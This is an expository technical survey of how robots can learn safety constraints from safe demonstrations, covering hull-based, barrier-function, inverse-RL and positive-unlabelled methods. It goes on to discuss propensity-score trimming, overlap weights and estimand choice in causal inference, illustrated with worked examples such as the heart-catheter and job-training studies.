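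While the robot works, it follows its learned policy as long as

g(x) > L · K · ‖u‖

Here ‖u‖ is the size of the commanded movement, K limits how far the state can move per unit of command, and L is the *Lipschitz constant* of g, a cap on how fast g can change per unit of distance. The right-hand side is the most g could fall in one step, so if the inequality holds, the robot can't cross the boundary on that step. If it fails, the robot tries a tiny random movement, checks whether g rose, and moves in whichever direction raises it. The movements shrink as the robot gets closer to the boundary, and in the worst case it halts.

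Lee and colleagues prove that a robot controlled this way never breaks the constraint if it starts inside the estimated boundary and the boundary encloses no forbidden state. The guarantee depends mostly on the second condition. The demonstrator never visited a forbidden state, but a boundary drawn around a finite set of visited states also encloses the states between them, and safe demonstrations can't show that none of those are forbidden.

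In a simulated task where a robot arm pushed a cylinder to a target, the method had 83% fewer collisions than the same learned policy without the safeguard, but it completed only 65% as many runs. The results were better on a real surgical robot, which followed a line on a piece of gauze while a moving platform shook it. The demonstrations had included no shaking. Collisions, defined as deviations of more than 4 millimetres, fell from 76% of runs to 12%, and completed runs rose from 24% to 52%. The other 36% of runs with the safeguard halted. Staying near familiar states helped here because the task was to stay near a line.

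### Barrier functions for familiar states

Checking only the current state may be too late for a fast car, which can still be within the demonstrated states but already unable to avoid leaving them. A control barrier function accounts for this because it is meant to be positive only where some action can keep the system in the safe set from then on. In *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023) train one from camera images of safe demonstrations, with no examples of violations.

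The method has to create its own negative examples. It first trains a model of which actions the demonstrator tends to take in each state. It then samples random actions at demonstrated states, keeps those that have low probability under that model, and uses a learned dynamics model to predict where each one leads one time step later. It labels the resulting states unsafe and trains the barrier function to be negative there and positive on the demonstrations. So "unsafe" means "reached by an action the demonstrator would probably not have taken". Some of those states may be harmless, and an unusual action can even lead to a state that appears elsewhere in the demonstrations.

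Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a robot crossing a room with an obstacle in the middle and on a car in a corridor with four right-angle turns. They had 5,000 short recordings for the robot and 450 for the car. The figures below are percentages of time spent in collision, which for the robot includes time outside the room.

| Filter | Robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 81.00% |
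| In-distribution barrier function | 0.28% | 1.56% |
| Block improbable actions, strictest setting | 2.48% | 8.78% |
| Block actions where learned dynamics models disagree, best setting | 42.88% | 78.60% |

The strict filter on improbable actions came closest, but it changed the car's commands much more, scoring 751 on the paper's measure of such changes, compared with 278 for the barrier function. This result supports looking ahead, though the unfiltered controllers were easy to improve on. The car's controller drove straight at 3.5 metres per second, so it was bound to hit a wall at the first corner.

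Castañeda and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't guarantee that the system stays among familiar states, because training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of points. They also require that the demonstrations contain no state from which failure is already inevitable, and they collected the car data by hand to ensure this.

Two papers from 2025 keep this aim but equate unfamiliar with unsafe less strictly. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) trains on recordings that include labelled unsafe states. It adds a penalty that lowers the barrier function's value at states reached by randomly sampled actions, while keeping the penalty from raising the value of recorded states. An unfamiliar state therefore tends to score lower than a familiar one even if both are safe, but it doesn't automatically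 count as a violation. In four simulated environments, this method kept systems safer than in-distribution barrier functions did, with little loss of task performance. *V-OCBF* (Tayal, 2025) trains without a model of the dynamics and updates the barrier function only with actions that the dataset supports, which avoids scoring actions nobody recorded. Its filter had substantially fewer safety violations than the methods it was compared with.

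### Whether such a learner can do anything new

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) objects that a learner confined to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour replays that behaviour, "cannot meaningfully generalize", and may do very badly on a new task. Kim, Swamy and colleagues want a kitchen robot to learn not to break plates, whatever its job. If it has only seen someone make a sandwich and forbids everything else, it can't clear the table. They instead learn one constraint from demonstrations of many tasks. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues) groups the convex-hull method with one-class methods and criticises both for overfitting to the demonstrator's data.

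The theorems support two replies. Convexity means that the learner can do more than replay demonstrations. It may use any policy whose expected features match those of a mixture of demonstrated policies, including one like D that no one demonstrated. The simulated car, for example, drove straight on although its demonstrations contained only turns. Maximality means that any learner that permits more relies on something other than the demonstrations, because some constraint that fits them all would make the extra behaviour unsafe.

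How well the first reply works depends on the features. In a world with finitely many states and actions, the engineer can use the occupancy of each state-action pair as a feature. The assumption that costs are weighted sums then holds automatically. But a pair that no demonstration visits has zero occupancy throughout the hull, so the learner can never leave the demonstrated region. If the reward depends only on states and actions, one of the demonstrated policies is already the best choice, which is why the imitator tied with the hull in the grid worlds. Kim and colleagues are right for these features, except when the dynamics change.

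At the junction, Lindner and colleagues used only the four features that measured unsafe events. They left out the features recording whether the car went left, right or straight, and noted that including them would require more, and more diverse, demonstrations. If "went straight" had been a feature, every demonstration would have scored zero on it, and the hull would have excluded going straight. The car could generalise because an engineer already knew that its direction didn't matter for safety, which is reasonable knowledge to use but didn't come from the demonstrations.

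The second reply is correct, but it covers only what is certain given the demonstrations and the chosen features. A policy just outside the hull may still be very likely to be safe. Kim and colleagues assume that the true constraint belongs to a known, limited class, and such knowledge can justify permitting more. So the disagreement is mostly about how much an engineer can claim to know about the constraint in advance. When the engineer can claim very little and a violation would be serious, the strict view has the better case.

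### The pass at 1.6 metres per second

On this view, the robot that is running late may not pass a person at 1.6 metres per second, because none of the 200 recorded passes was faster than 1.2. The ban applies regardless of why no faster passes were recorded.

The safety theorem applies only if the features can express the true rule. Suppose the engineer describes each of the operator's routines only by its average passing speed, and these averages run from 0.7 to 1.1. A robot that makes half its passes at 0.4 and half at 1.6 averages 1.0, which is inside the hull. If the true rule caps the speed of every pass, average speed can't express it, so the theorem doesn't apply. The engineer can fix this by adding the share of passes above 1.2 as a feature. That share is zero in every routine, so it is zero throughout the hull.

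A one-class method would classify each pass by its own speed and reject 1.6 directly, but it might also reject speeds the operator used. Lee and colleagues set their boundary to leave out roughly 5% of the demonstrated states as possible outliers. Here that would be about ten passes, enough to exclude all five above 1.1.

The rule also forbids undemonstrated slow speeds. The slowest recorded pass was at 0.4 metres per second, so the robot may not pass a person at 0.2, just as it may not pass at 1.6, and it may not stop beside them. If the robot is to have a fallback for when no demonstrated action is available, someone has to declare that fallback safe on other grounds, as Lindner and colleagues did for the car that stood still.

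## Second view: forbid what the demonstrator gave up reward to avoid

The operator had no reason to crawl past people at 0.2 metres per second, so the recordings would contain no such passes even if they were acceptable. But an operator with a parcel to deliver might spend 90 seconds every day going round a loading bay that takes 40 seconds to cross. That operator gives up 50 seconds each time, most likely because the robot is not supposed to cross the bay.

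On the second view, the demonstrator's avoidance of a state is evidence that the state is forbidden if going there would have earned more reward. The learner forbids the states and actions that the demonstrator gave up reward to avoid, and permits the rest. Baert and colleagues describe the unvisited states as a mixture of forbidden states and allowed states with little reward. They want high costs only on the forbidden ones.

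Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule a precise form. Let the advantage A(s, a) be the extra total reward from taking action a once in state s and then returning to the demonstrator's policy, compared with following that policy throughout. A learned cost function is acceptable under these conditions:

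- An action that the demonstrator takes has the same expected cost as the demonstrator's policy in that state.
- An action that the demonstrator never takes, with A > 0, has a higher expected cost.
- An action that the demonstrator never takes, with A ≤ 0, has no higher expected cost.

A reward-seeking demonstrator would take a profitable action unless it was forbidden, so the demonstrations imply that the profitable actions it avoided are forbidden. They don't show whether an unprofitable action is forbidden, because the demonstrator would avoid it either way. This view permits unprofitable actions by default, and its main risk is that some of them are forbidden.

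### Cheaper paths must break a rule

Chou and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It takes as input the start, the goal, the robot's equations of motion and the objective that the demonstrator was minimising, such as path length, but not the forbidden region. Any path that respects the known limits and has a lower objective value than an optimal demonstration must enter that region somewhere, so the algorithm gets examples of unsafe behaviour without anyone driving a robot through it.

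1. The learner samples cheaper paths with a method called *hit-and-run*. It treats a whole path as one point in a space with many dimensions. From one cheaper path, it picks a random direction and moves a random distance, provided that the result is still a cheaper path the robot could drive. After many repetitions, the samples spread evenly over all such paths.
2. It divides the space into cells and gives each cell z an unknown value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed.
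3. An integer-programming solver looks for values that satisfy

 Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells on each demonstration

 Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells on each cheaper path

4. To find the cells that are certainly forbidden, the learner takes each undecided cell in turn, requires it to be allowed, and runs the solver again. If no solution exists, the cell must be forbidden.

A long path that earns more reward than the demonstration is weak evidence, because any of the cells not yet known to be safe could be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample higher-reward paths that differ from a demonstration at a single point. The demonstration proves the other points are safe, so the changed point must be forbidden.

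They show how much information the higher-reward paths add in a 5-by-5 grid, where the demonstrator takes the shortest routes around a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) possible forbidden sets.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the safe paths | Sets that fit the safe paths and the inferred unsafe paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
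| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

After four demonstrations, the safe paths have covered 17 cells. Each of the other eight could be allowed or forbidden, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of forbidden cells. The inferred unsafe paths prove that six of the eight are forbidden and that at least one of the remaining two is, which leaves three possible sets.

More demonstrations would not resolve the ambiguity between the two cells, because no task in this grid has a higher-reward path that crosses only one of them. The same ambiguity arises when two forbidden cells, one behind the other, block a doorway. Every shortcut through the doorway crosses both, so the demonstrator's detour shows only that at least one of them is forbidden.

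The same problem explains why the learner can prove only the outer shell of a thick forbidden region unsafe, to a depth of one step, Δx. With continuous paths instead of separate time steps, the shell shrinks to the boundary. The learner may be unable to prove even parts of this shell unsafe. When the cost is path length, the best route beside a long straight wall is already a straight line, so no shorter path enters the wall at just one point. In the experiments, the cells that the learner could prove unsafe therefore tended to cover much less than the true region.

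Chou and colleagues fill in the rest by preferring maps in which neighbouring cells have the same status. This improved the results, and in one experiment the solver recovered a U-shaped region exactly. However, the filled-in cells are not guaranteed to be correct, because they depend on the preference as well as the demonstrations.

### Allowing for imperfect demonstrators

Exact optimality is a lot to ask of human operators, who dawdle and take wrong turnings. Maximum-entropy methods assume only that better routes are more likely. In Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a demonstrator under constraint C follows a trajectory ξ with probability

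P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

Here R(ξ) is the total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The demonstrator moves at random when β is zero and comes closer to always choosing the best route as β grows.

The recorded trajectories have fixed rewards, so the constraint that makes them most probable is the one that permits them all and has the smallest Z(C). The learner shrinks Z(C) by forbidding routes that the demonstrator would be expected to take often but never took.

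In an example with β = 1, three routes lead to the same office. The route through a laboratory has a reward of 10, the one through the lobby 9, and the one through the basement 4. The operator took the lobby route on all 20 recorded trips.

| Constraint | Probability of the lobby on one trip | Probability of the lobby on all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | about 4 in a trillion |
| Basement forbidden | 26.9% | about 4 in a trillion |
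| Laboratory forbidden | 99.3% | 87% |
| Both forbidden | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the laboratory explains nearly everything about these trips. Forbidding the basement as well makes them only slightly more probable, because the operator would rarely have gone there anyway, but that is enough for maximum likelihood to select both constraints. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any set of state-action pairs may serve as the constraint, maximum likelihood always selects the trivial solution, which forbids every pair that does not appear in the demonstrations.

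The preference for the smallest constraint prevents this. Liu and colleagues express it by subtracting a penalty α|C| from the objective, where |C| is the size of the constraint and α sets how much each addition must improve the fit. Scobee and Sastry instead add constraints one at a time. At each step, they choose the one that removes the most probability from routes the demonstrator never took, and they stop when the next addition barely improves the fit. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded and predicted trajectories, which is zero for a perfect match. In the example, forbidding the laboratory reduces the divergence from 1.32 to 0.007. Forbidding the basement could reduce it by at most another 0.007, far below Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, so the basement stays permitted.

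With this stopping rule, more trips of the same kind would never change the result, because the divergence depends on the proportions of different routes, not their number. Under the probability formula, more trips do provide evidence. If the basement were permitted and the laboratory forbidden, the chance of no basement visits in 1,000 trips would be about 0.1%. But with β = 2 that chance would be 96%, and nobody knows an operator's β well enough to predict such rare choices. The formula also assumes that a route has zero probability only if it is forbidden. The stopping rule keeps the learner from relying on that assumption where it is weakest.

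Scobee and Sastry also tried the method on 16 volunteers walking across a room. They learned a reward from walks through the empty space, then put an obstacle on the floor and recorded new walks. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle. It missed some blocked squares, but the ones it marked made the missed ones unlikely to be visited. It also marked three unblocked squares. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle, but possibly with more false alarms.

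### Learning the constraint and the policy in turns

Listing candidate constraints works in a small grid but not for a robot with dozens of continuous measurements. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik and colleagues) replaces the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. Training alternates between two updates.

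1. With ζ fixed, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding pairs with low ζ.
2. With the policy fixed, the learner adjusts ζ in the direction

 (average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's trajectories)

The second update raises ζ where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where the policy goes. Where both go equally often, the two terms cancel. If the policy finds a high-reward shortcut that the demonstrator never used, ζ falls there, and in the next round the policy has to take another route. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1 everywhere, which favours small constraints.

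Baert and colleagues derive a similar procedure differently. They describe behaviour by features and look for a policy with high reward and high randomness whose average features match the demonstrator's. Each feature has a weight λ, which rises while the policy shows more of that feature than the demonstrator does and never falls below zero. The learned cost is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Their version also suits environments with random outcomes, where the formula for P(ξ) holds only approximately.

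Malik and colleagues found that constraints that forbid little carry over better to other robots. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to two others, a simple point robot and a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both performed as well as an expert. Two comparison methods, one that trained a classifier and one that trained an imitation learner, produced constraints that also prevented violations, but these forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint.

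### Treating unvisited states as unlabelled

Most states that a high-reward policy visits may be harmless, so positive-unlabelled learning leaves them unlabelled and labels only the demonstrated states as feasible. In *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Peng and Billard (2024) first train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its output is the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations, which is not yet the probability that the state is feasible.

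To convert one into the other, they assume that every feasible state has the same chance f of coming from the demonstrations. It follows that

P(feasible | s) = P(demonstrated | s) / f

Their experiments set f to 0.4, so a state counts as feasible if the classifier's output is above 0.2. If a stretch of corridor contains three samples from the demonstrations and seven from the policy, a well-trained classifier outputs 0.3 there, and dividing by 0.4 gives a 75% probability that the stretch is feasible. An ordinary cut-off of 0.5 on the classifier's output would have forbidden it. With one sample from the demonstrations and nine from the policy, the probability is 25%, and the learner forbids the stretch.

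The assumption requires the demonstrator and the policy to divide their time among feasible states in the same way. If the demonstrator avoids a harmless corridor out of habit and the policy uses it, the learner will forbid that corridor. The selection rule in Peng and Billard's later paper, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, is based on distance from the demonstrations, so it could make the same mistake when the avoided corridor is far from them.

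Training in turns can also make the classifier forget a constraint. Once the classifier forbids an area, the policy stops going there, so the next round has no data from that area and the classifier may drift back to permitting it. Peng and Billard therefore keep a memory of representative infeasible states and reuse them in later rounds. The classifier has no examples of states that neither the demonstrator nor any policy visits. A term in the training objective raises the classifier's output across the whole state space, so these states tend to end up permitted.

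### What the learner must already know

The learner must first know the demonstrator's reward. If an operator avoids the loading bay because it is noisy, a learner that assumes the operator cares only about travel time will wrongly infer that the bay is forbidden, which is merely inconvenient. But if the learner underestimates how much the operator would have gained from a shortcut, it may infer that the operator had little reason to take it, and so permit something forbidden.

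The demonstrator must also come close to the best permitted behaviour. Baert and colleagues acknowledge that their method may assign high costs to harmless areas if the demonstrator behaved suboptimally. Chou and colleagues can allow for a known amount of slack. If a demonstration's cost is at most 1 + δ times the optimum, only paths with a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ are certainly unsafe. For the 90-second detour and a slack of 10%, the limit is about 82 seconds. The 40-second crossing still counts as forbidden, but an unused 85-second route may be permitted. They also tested human steering in a driving simulator, using a gradual scale of suspicion for paths with up to 10% lower cost. The recovered map had a higher error than in their other experiments.

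Finally, the learner has to predict where unused actions would have led. A higher-reward path is evidence only if the robot could have driven it. Scobee and Sastry count physical limits as constraints too, so a motor that can't exceed 1.2 metres per second would produce a learned speed limit of 1.2, even if 1.6 is safe. Baert and colleagues tested a method that samples higher-reward paths in a grid world. It recovered the true constraints every time when the outcomes of moves were certain, but became unreliable as they became more random.

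In a recent method, Zhang and colleagues learn a model of the dynamics from the safe demonstrations themselves. They take short windows of recorded commands, add random noise, and use the model to predict the result. They keep the altered sequences predicted to earn more reward than the originals, including an estimate of the reward after the window. If the expert is exactly optimal and the predictions are exact, a better sequence must break the constraint in at least one step. Training then raises the average cost of the whole window, so it may also penalize steps that did not break the constraint. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report that a large share of the states they selected were infeasible.

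In four simulated mazes, the forbidden region that Zhang and colleagues learned overlapped the true one with a mean score of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method scored 0.43, even though it also had recordings that could contain violations. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced average violations by 35% to 97% compared with that earlier method. So safe recordings can provide enough information about the dynamics for this kind of inference, at least near the demonstrated paths. Further away, the learned model has no data, which they list as a limitation.

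### A danger that never tempted anyone

If nobody wanted to visit a state, the recordings look the same whether that state is unsafe or harmless. In Scobee and Sastry's grid world, the start was in the bottom-left corner, the goal was in the bottom-right, and one of the true constraints banned moving diagonally up and to the left. A demonstrator heading right would almost never make that move anyway, so the algorithm didn't identify the ban. Similarly, the learner in the route example would still permit entering the basement if it were flooded.

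This does little harm while the robot does the demonstrator's job, because the robot also has no reward to gain from the actions left unforbidden. It can become dangerous when the job changes. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint keeps the robot away from actions that are forbidden and would raise reward in both the old task and the new one. The guarantee does not cover an action that would raise reward only in the new task. In their four grid worlds, learned constraints stayed safe when the reward at the goal grew and moves became more random, but the layout of each grid stayed the same. A new goal on the far side of an untested hazard would be a harder test.

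Common benchmarks make this weakness hard to see. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, the simulated robots move more easily backwards than forwards and earn reward for distance, and the constraint forbids going far backwards. Baert and colleagues use robots of the same kind. These constraints block the movement that would earn an unconstrained robot the most reward, so the policy reaches the forbidden states early in training. Good scores show that the methods find high-reward violations, but are little evidence that they find others.

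One response is to limit the estimated value of unfamiliar states. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* does this instead of trying to recover the smallest constraint. When the policy reaches a state unlike the demonstrated ones, training penalises any estimate of an action's long-term value that exceeds the value at the nearest demonstrated state. A large reward is then less likely to draw the robot into a state whose safety is unknown. Demonstrations of other tasks would also help, because different tasks offer high rewards in different states.

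### Two answers for the robot that is running late

Whether the robot may pass a person at 1.6 metres per second now depends on what the operator would have gained from that speed. If the operator had always been in a hurry and had kept to a limit of 1.2, most of the 200 recorded passes would have been just below 1.2, but only five were above 1.1. Either the operator was seldom in a hurry or something else, such as a crowded corridor, called for lower speeds in the other passes.

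Suppose the operator was late on exactly those five passes, and that going at 1.6 instead of 1.2 would have earned one more unit of reward each time. Under the maximum-entropy formula with β = 1, an operator choosing between these two speeds would pick 1.6 on 73% of late passes if it were permitted. The chance of never picking it in five late passes would then be about 0.14%. An engineer who initially gave 1.6 even odds of being permitted would now put that probability at about 0.14% too, so the robot should not pass at that speed. The other 195 passes add almost no evidence if the operator had good reason to go slowly on them.

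Now suppose the operator gained nothing by hurrying, because the goods lift kept to its timetable. A pass at 1.6 would not have earned the operator more reward, so the method of Chou and colleagues infers nothing about that speed from the recordings. The maximum-entropy answer depends on how much reward the operator would have lost by going faster. If fast passes used more battery and so lost the operator five units of reward, a permitted speed of 1.6 would appear in only 0.7% of passes, and 200 passes would include none about 26% of the time. As with the basement, the stopping rule would leave it permitted. But if the operator was exactly indifferent between 1.2 and 1.6, the formula predicts each speed half the time, and 200 passes without 1.6 would look like overwhelming evidence of a ban. A real operator with nothing to gain may have kept to 1.2 out of habit, so inferring a ban would require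 assuming that indifferent people choose at random.

In the battery case, the learner permits 1.6 because the operator had a reason not to use it, which was to save battery. If the robot is late and saving time matters more, that reason no longer applies, and the learned constraint will not stop the robot from using 1.6.

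## Third view: limit the claim to the region the data cover

On the third view, the learner should make claims only about the states and actions that the demonstrations cover, and *abstain* on the rest, which means declining to call them safe or unsafe. No recording contains a pass at 1.6 metres per second, so the learner should abstain on it, whereas it would forbid the pass on the first view and might permit it on the second.

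Causal researchers routinely do something similar when part of their population lacks positivity. They change the *estimand*, the quantity a study sets out to estimate for a specific population. In the earlier drug example, nobody in the smallest group took the new drug, so the average effect for all 246 people could be anywhere from +10 to +16 points. For the other 231 people, the average effect is +14 points (ignoring sampling error), and estimating it requires no guess about the smallest group.

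Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, defend this choice by pointing to randomised experiments, which often study unrepresentative people to get a more precise result. A narrow answer can also be enough. For example, one well-studied group can show whether a drug harms anyone at all. Crump and colleagues still recommend reporting the broad estimate alongside the narrow one.

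### Why rare treatments make an average unstable

Suppose N patients share the same characteristics and a fraction e of them took the new drug. The estimated effect for these patients is the difference between two averages, one over Ne people and the other over N(1 − e). If outcomes have the same variance σ² on both drugs, the variance of the difference is

σ²/(Ne) + σ²/(N(1 − e)) = (σ²/N) · 1/(e(1 − e))

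The last factor is smallest when half the patients took each drug, and it grows without limit as e approaches 0 or 1. Weighting each patient by one over the probability of the drug they took runs into the same problem:

| Propensity score e | Weight on new drug, 1/e | Weight on standard drug, 1/(1 − e) | Variance factor, 1/(e(1 − e)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.11 | 11.1 |
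| 0.01 | 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

In a group of 1,000 patients with e = 0.01, ten took the new drug, and each of them stands in for 100 people. One extra relapse among the ten raises the group's estimated relapse rate by 10 percentage points. With e = 0.5, one extra relapse raises it by 0.2 percentage points.

### Where to cut

*Trimming* means dropping patients whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. It removes the patients who add most to the variance, but it also shrinks the sample, which increases the variance. Crump and colleagues looked for the cut-off that balances these two effects.

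Let k stand for 1/(e(1 − e)), n for the number of patients kept, and S for the sum of k over those patients. The variance of the average effect among them is σ²S/n². Keeping one more patient adds k to S and about 2n to n², so the variance falls only if k/S is less than 2n/n², or

k < 2S/n

Since S/n is the average k of the patients already kept, a patient is worth keeping if their k is less than twice that average. The best range of propensity scores therefore runs from α to 1 − α, where

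1/(α(1 − α)) = 2 × (average of 1/(e(1 − e)) among the patients kept)

If no patient's k exceeds twice the average for the full sample, the analyst keeps every patient. The rule doesn't use outcomes, so an analyst can't use it to pick the population with the most favorable result.

If propensity scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equation gives a cut-off of about 0.102. Without trimming, the variance in this case would be infinite, even though nobody has a propensity score of exactly 0 or 1. Crump and colleagues also tried U-shaped, humped and lopsided distributions. In all of them, keeping scores between 0.1 and 0.9 gave a variance at most 4% above the optimum. The published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), made this range a rule of thumb, and many analysts now use it without solving the equation.

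The rule of thumb can increase variance when one treatment is rare throughout the population. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) gives an example in which one group is 20 times the size of the other. Trimming at 0.1 and 0.9 discards so many usable cases that the variance is a third higher than with no trimming.

### Heart catheters in intensive care

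Right heart catheterisation measures how well the heart is working, using a tube threaded into it. The procedure can guide treatment, but it can also cause infections and blood clots. Doctors believed in it so firmly that most refused to let chance decide which of their patients had it, so an attempted randomised trial failed. Researchers therefore turned to the records of 5,735 critically ill patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure within 24 hours of admission.

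Crump and colleagues estimated each patient's propensity score from 72 characteristics. *Defining the Study Population for an Observational Study to Ensure Sufficient Overlap* (Traskin and Small, 2012) reports that the optimal cut-off was 0.1026. Trimming at that cut-off kept 82% of the patients. It dropped 16% because they were very unlikely to have the procedure and 2% because they were almost certain to have it.

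In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the trimmed analysis estimated that 30-day survival was 5.90 percentage points lower with the procedure (standard error 1.43). Without trimming, inverse-probability weighting estimated that it was 5.93 points lower for all patients (standard error 2.46) and 5.81 points lower for the patients who had the procedure (standard error 2.67). The researchers would have needed about three times as many patients to reduce the standard error from 2.46 to 1.43 without trimming.

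The trimmed and untrimmed estimates are nearly the same, so narrowing the population seems to have lost little here. But the untrimmed estimates are too imprecise to confirm this, and the effect for the full population could differ from the trimmed result by several points.

### Narrowing without a cut-off

With a hard cut-off, a patient with a score of 0.101 counts fully and one with a score of 0.099 doesn't count at all. Li and colleagues recommend *overlap weights*, which reduce patients' influence gradually. Each patient on the new drug gets the weight 1 − e, and each patient on the standard drug gets the weight e, where e is the patient's score.

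In a group of 1,000 with e = 0.01, the ten patients on the new drug then have the same total weight as the 990 on the standard drug, 9.9. In an equally large group with e = 0.5, each side has a total weight of 250. The lopsided group therefore contributes only about 4% as much as the balanced one. If the variance of outcomes is constant, no other weighting that makes the two sides comparable gives a more precise estimate in large samples.

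Li and colleagues show how overlap weights prevent extreme weights in a comparison of medical spending by White and Asian Americans. Inverse-probability weighting gave one Asian woman with an unusually high body mass index 32% of the total weight of all 1,522 Asian respondents, while overlap weights gave nobody more than 0.08%. In the catheter data, the estimated reduction in survival with overlap weights was 6.54 points with a standard error of 1.32, slightly more precise than the estimate from trimming.

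*Incremental interventions*, which Edward Kennedy introduced in 2019, change the treatment being studied. Usually a study compares a world where everyone takes the new drug with one where nobody does. Kennedy's approach estimates what would happen if everyone's odds of taking it changed by a chosen factor δ. The new probability is

q = δe / (δe + 1 − e)

If δ is 2, a propensity score of 0.5 becomes 0.67, 0.1 becomes 0.18, and 0.01 becomes 0.02. A score of 0 stays at 0, so the method never requires the outcome of a treatment that a patient could not have received. This is why Bonvini and colleagues can say that it doesn't need positivity. The weights also stay small. For a patient on the new drug, the weight is q/e, which can't exceed 2 when δ is 2, whereas 1/e can reach 100 or more.

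In the drug example, doubling the odds would raise the relapse rate by about 2 points across all 246 people. The 15 people in the empty group would all stay on the standard drug, so the unknown relapse rate doesn't affect the answer. A hospital could adopt such a policy, for example by making the new drug easier to get. But the estimate doesn't help a doctor who is considering the new drug for one of those 15.

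### An answer about whom?

The main objection to narrowing is that the result describes a different population from the one that people wanted to know about. Barnard, Huling and Wolfson (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection*, express this by splitting the error into two parts. Let τ be the effect for the original population and τₙ the effect for the narrower one. Then

average estimate − τ = (average estimate − τₙ) + (τₙ − τ)

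Trimming can reduce the first part, ordinary statistical bias, but it introduces the second, which they call *estimand mismatch*. In the drug example, the mismatch is between −2 and +4 points, depending on the missing relapse rate.

In *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025) simulated how this mismatch grows. Each case had one characteristic, a number between 0 and 1, and propensity scores were extreme near both ends of that range. They gradually widened these extreme regions. Without trimming, the confidence intervals were very wide but fluctuated around the true average effect. They then trimmed at whichever cut-off between 0.01 and 0.05 gave the shortest interval, as analysts often do. As overlap shrank, the trimmed estimate drifted away from the true average effect, and the share of intervals containing the true effect fell sharply.

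Ma and colleagues found the same pattern with data on 539 people from a randomised experiment in Pennsylvania that offered unemployed people bonuses for finding work. Randomisation gave them a trustworthy estimate of the effect for the whole group. They then selected from the data to create gaps in overlap, and when the gaps were large, the trimmed interval did not contain that estimate.

These tests were designed to be difficult for trimming. In the Pennsylvania data, Ma and colleagues gave extreme propensity scores to the people with the highest and lowest estimated effects, so trimming removed the people whose effects differed most from the rest. If the size of the effect is unrelated to the propensity score, the narrow and broad averages agree. But constraint learning is closer to the difficult case, because danger is one reason a demonstrator avoids a state.

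The narrower population may also be hard to define. Overlap weights favour patients who could easily have received either treatment, and Li and colleagues argue that these are often the patients whose doctors most need evidence. Barnard and colleagues object that access to treatment can depend on demographic factors, so a middling propensity score need not mean that doctors were in doubt. Crump and colleagues present their trimmed population as the one they can describe most precisely from the data, without claiming that it is interesting in itself. Bonvini and colleagues add that membership in this population depends on the sample, because the analyst has to estimate the propensity scores to determine who belongs.

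### Saying who is left

Defenders of trimming can reply that a narrower answer misleads only readers who take it for the broader one. Ma and colleagues don't dispute that standard methods work for the retained group; their trimmed intervals failed when applied to the whole population. If the analyst states that the answer covers only the retained group, readers can decide whether it is useful. Crump and colleagues note that their population depends only on recorded characteristics, so anyone with the fitted model can check whether a particular patient belongs to it.

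That check isn't much help to a reader who has only the published result. Traskin and Small quote the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's warning that a population defined by propensity scores is "likely to have little meaning to other investigators". They therefore fit a small decision tree that approximates the trimming rule using a few familiar characteristics.

They tried this on a job-training programme for disadvantaged workers, with a comparison group from a general survey. The optimal rule kept 584 of 2,787 people. A tree with two questions replaced that rule with a simple description of whom to keep, namely unmarried people who earned less than $9,870 in 1975. A tree with four levels of questions matched the optimal rule more closely but needed five groups to describe its population.

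| Population | Share of sample | Estimated effect on yearly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal trimming rule | 20.9% | −$2,509 | $819 |
| Tree with four levels | 19.9% | −$2,293 | $843 |
| Tree with two levels | 13.1% | −$360 | $882 |

The simplest description also changed the estimate the most. Traskin and Small take this as a sign that the effect differs between people. Given the standard errors, the change could also be partly due to chance, but a reader who saw only one row would get a very different idea of the programme. In the catheter study, readable rules from trees with up to ten levels reduced the variance by less than 15% compared with using all the patients, and Traskin and Small concluded that it was better to keep everyone.

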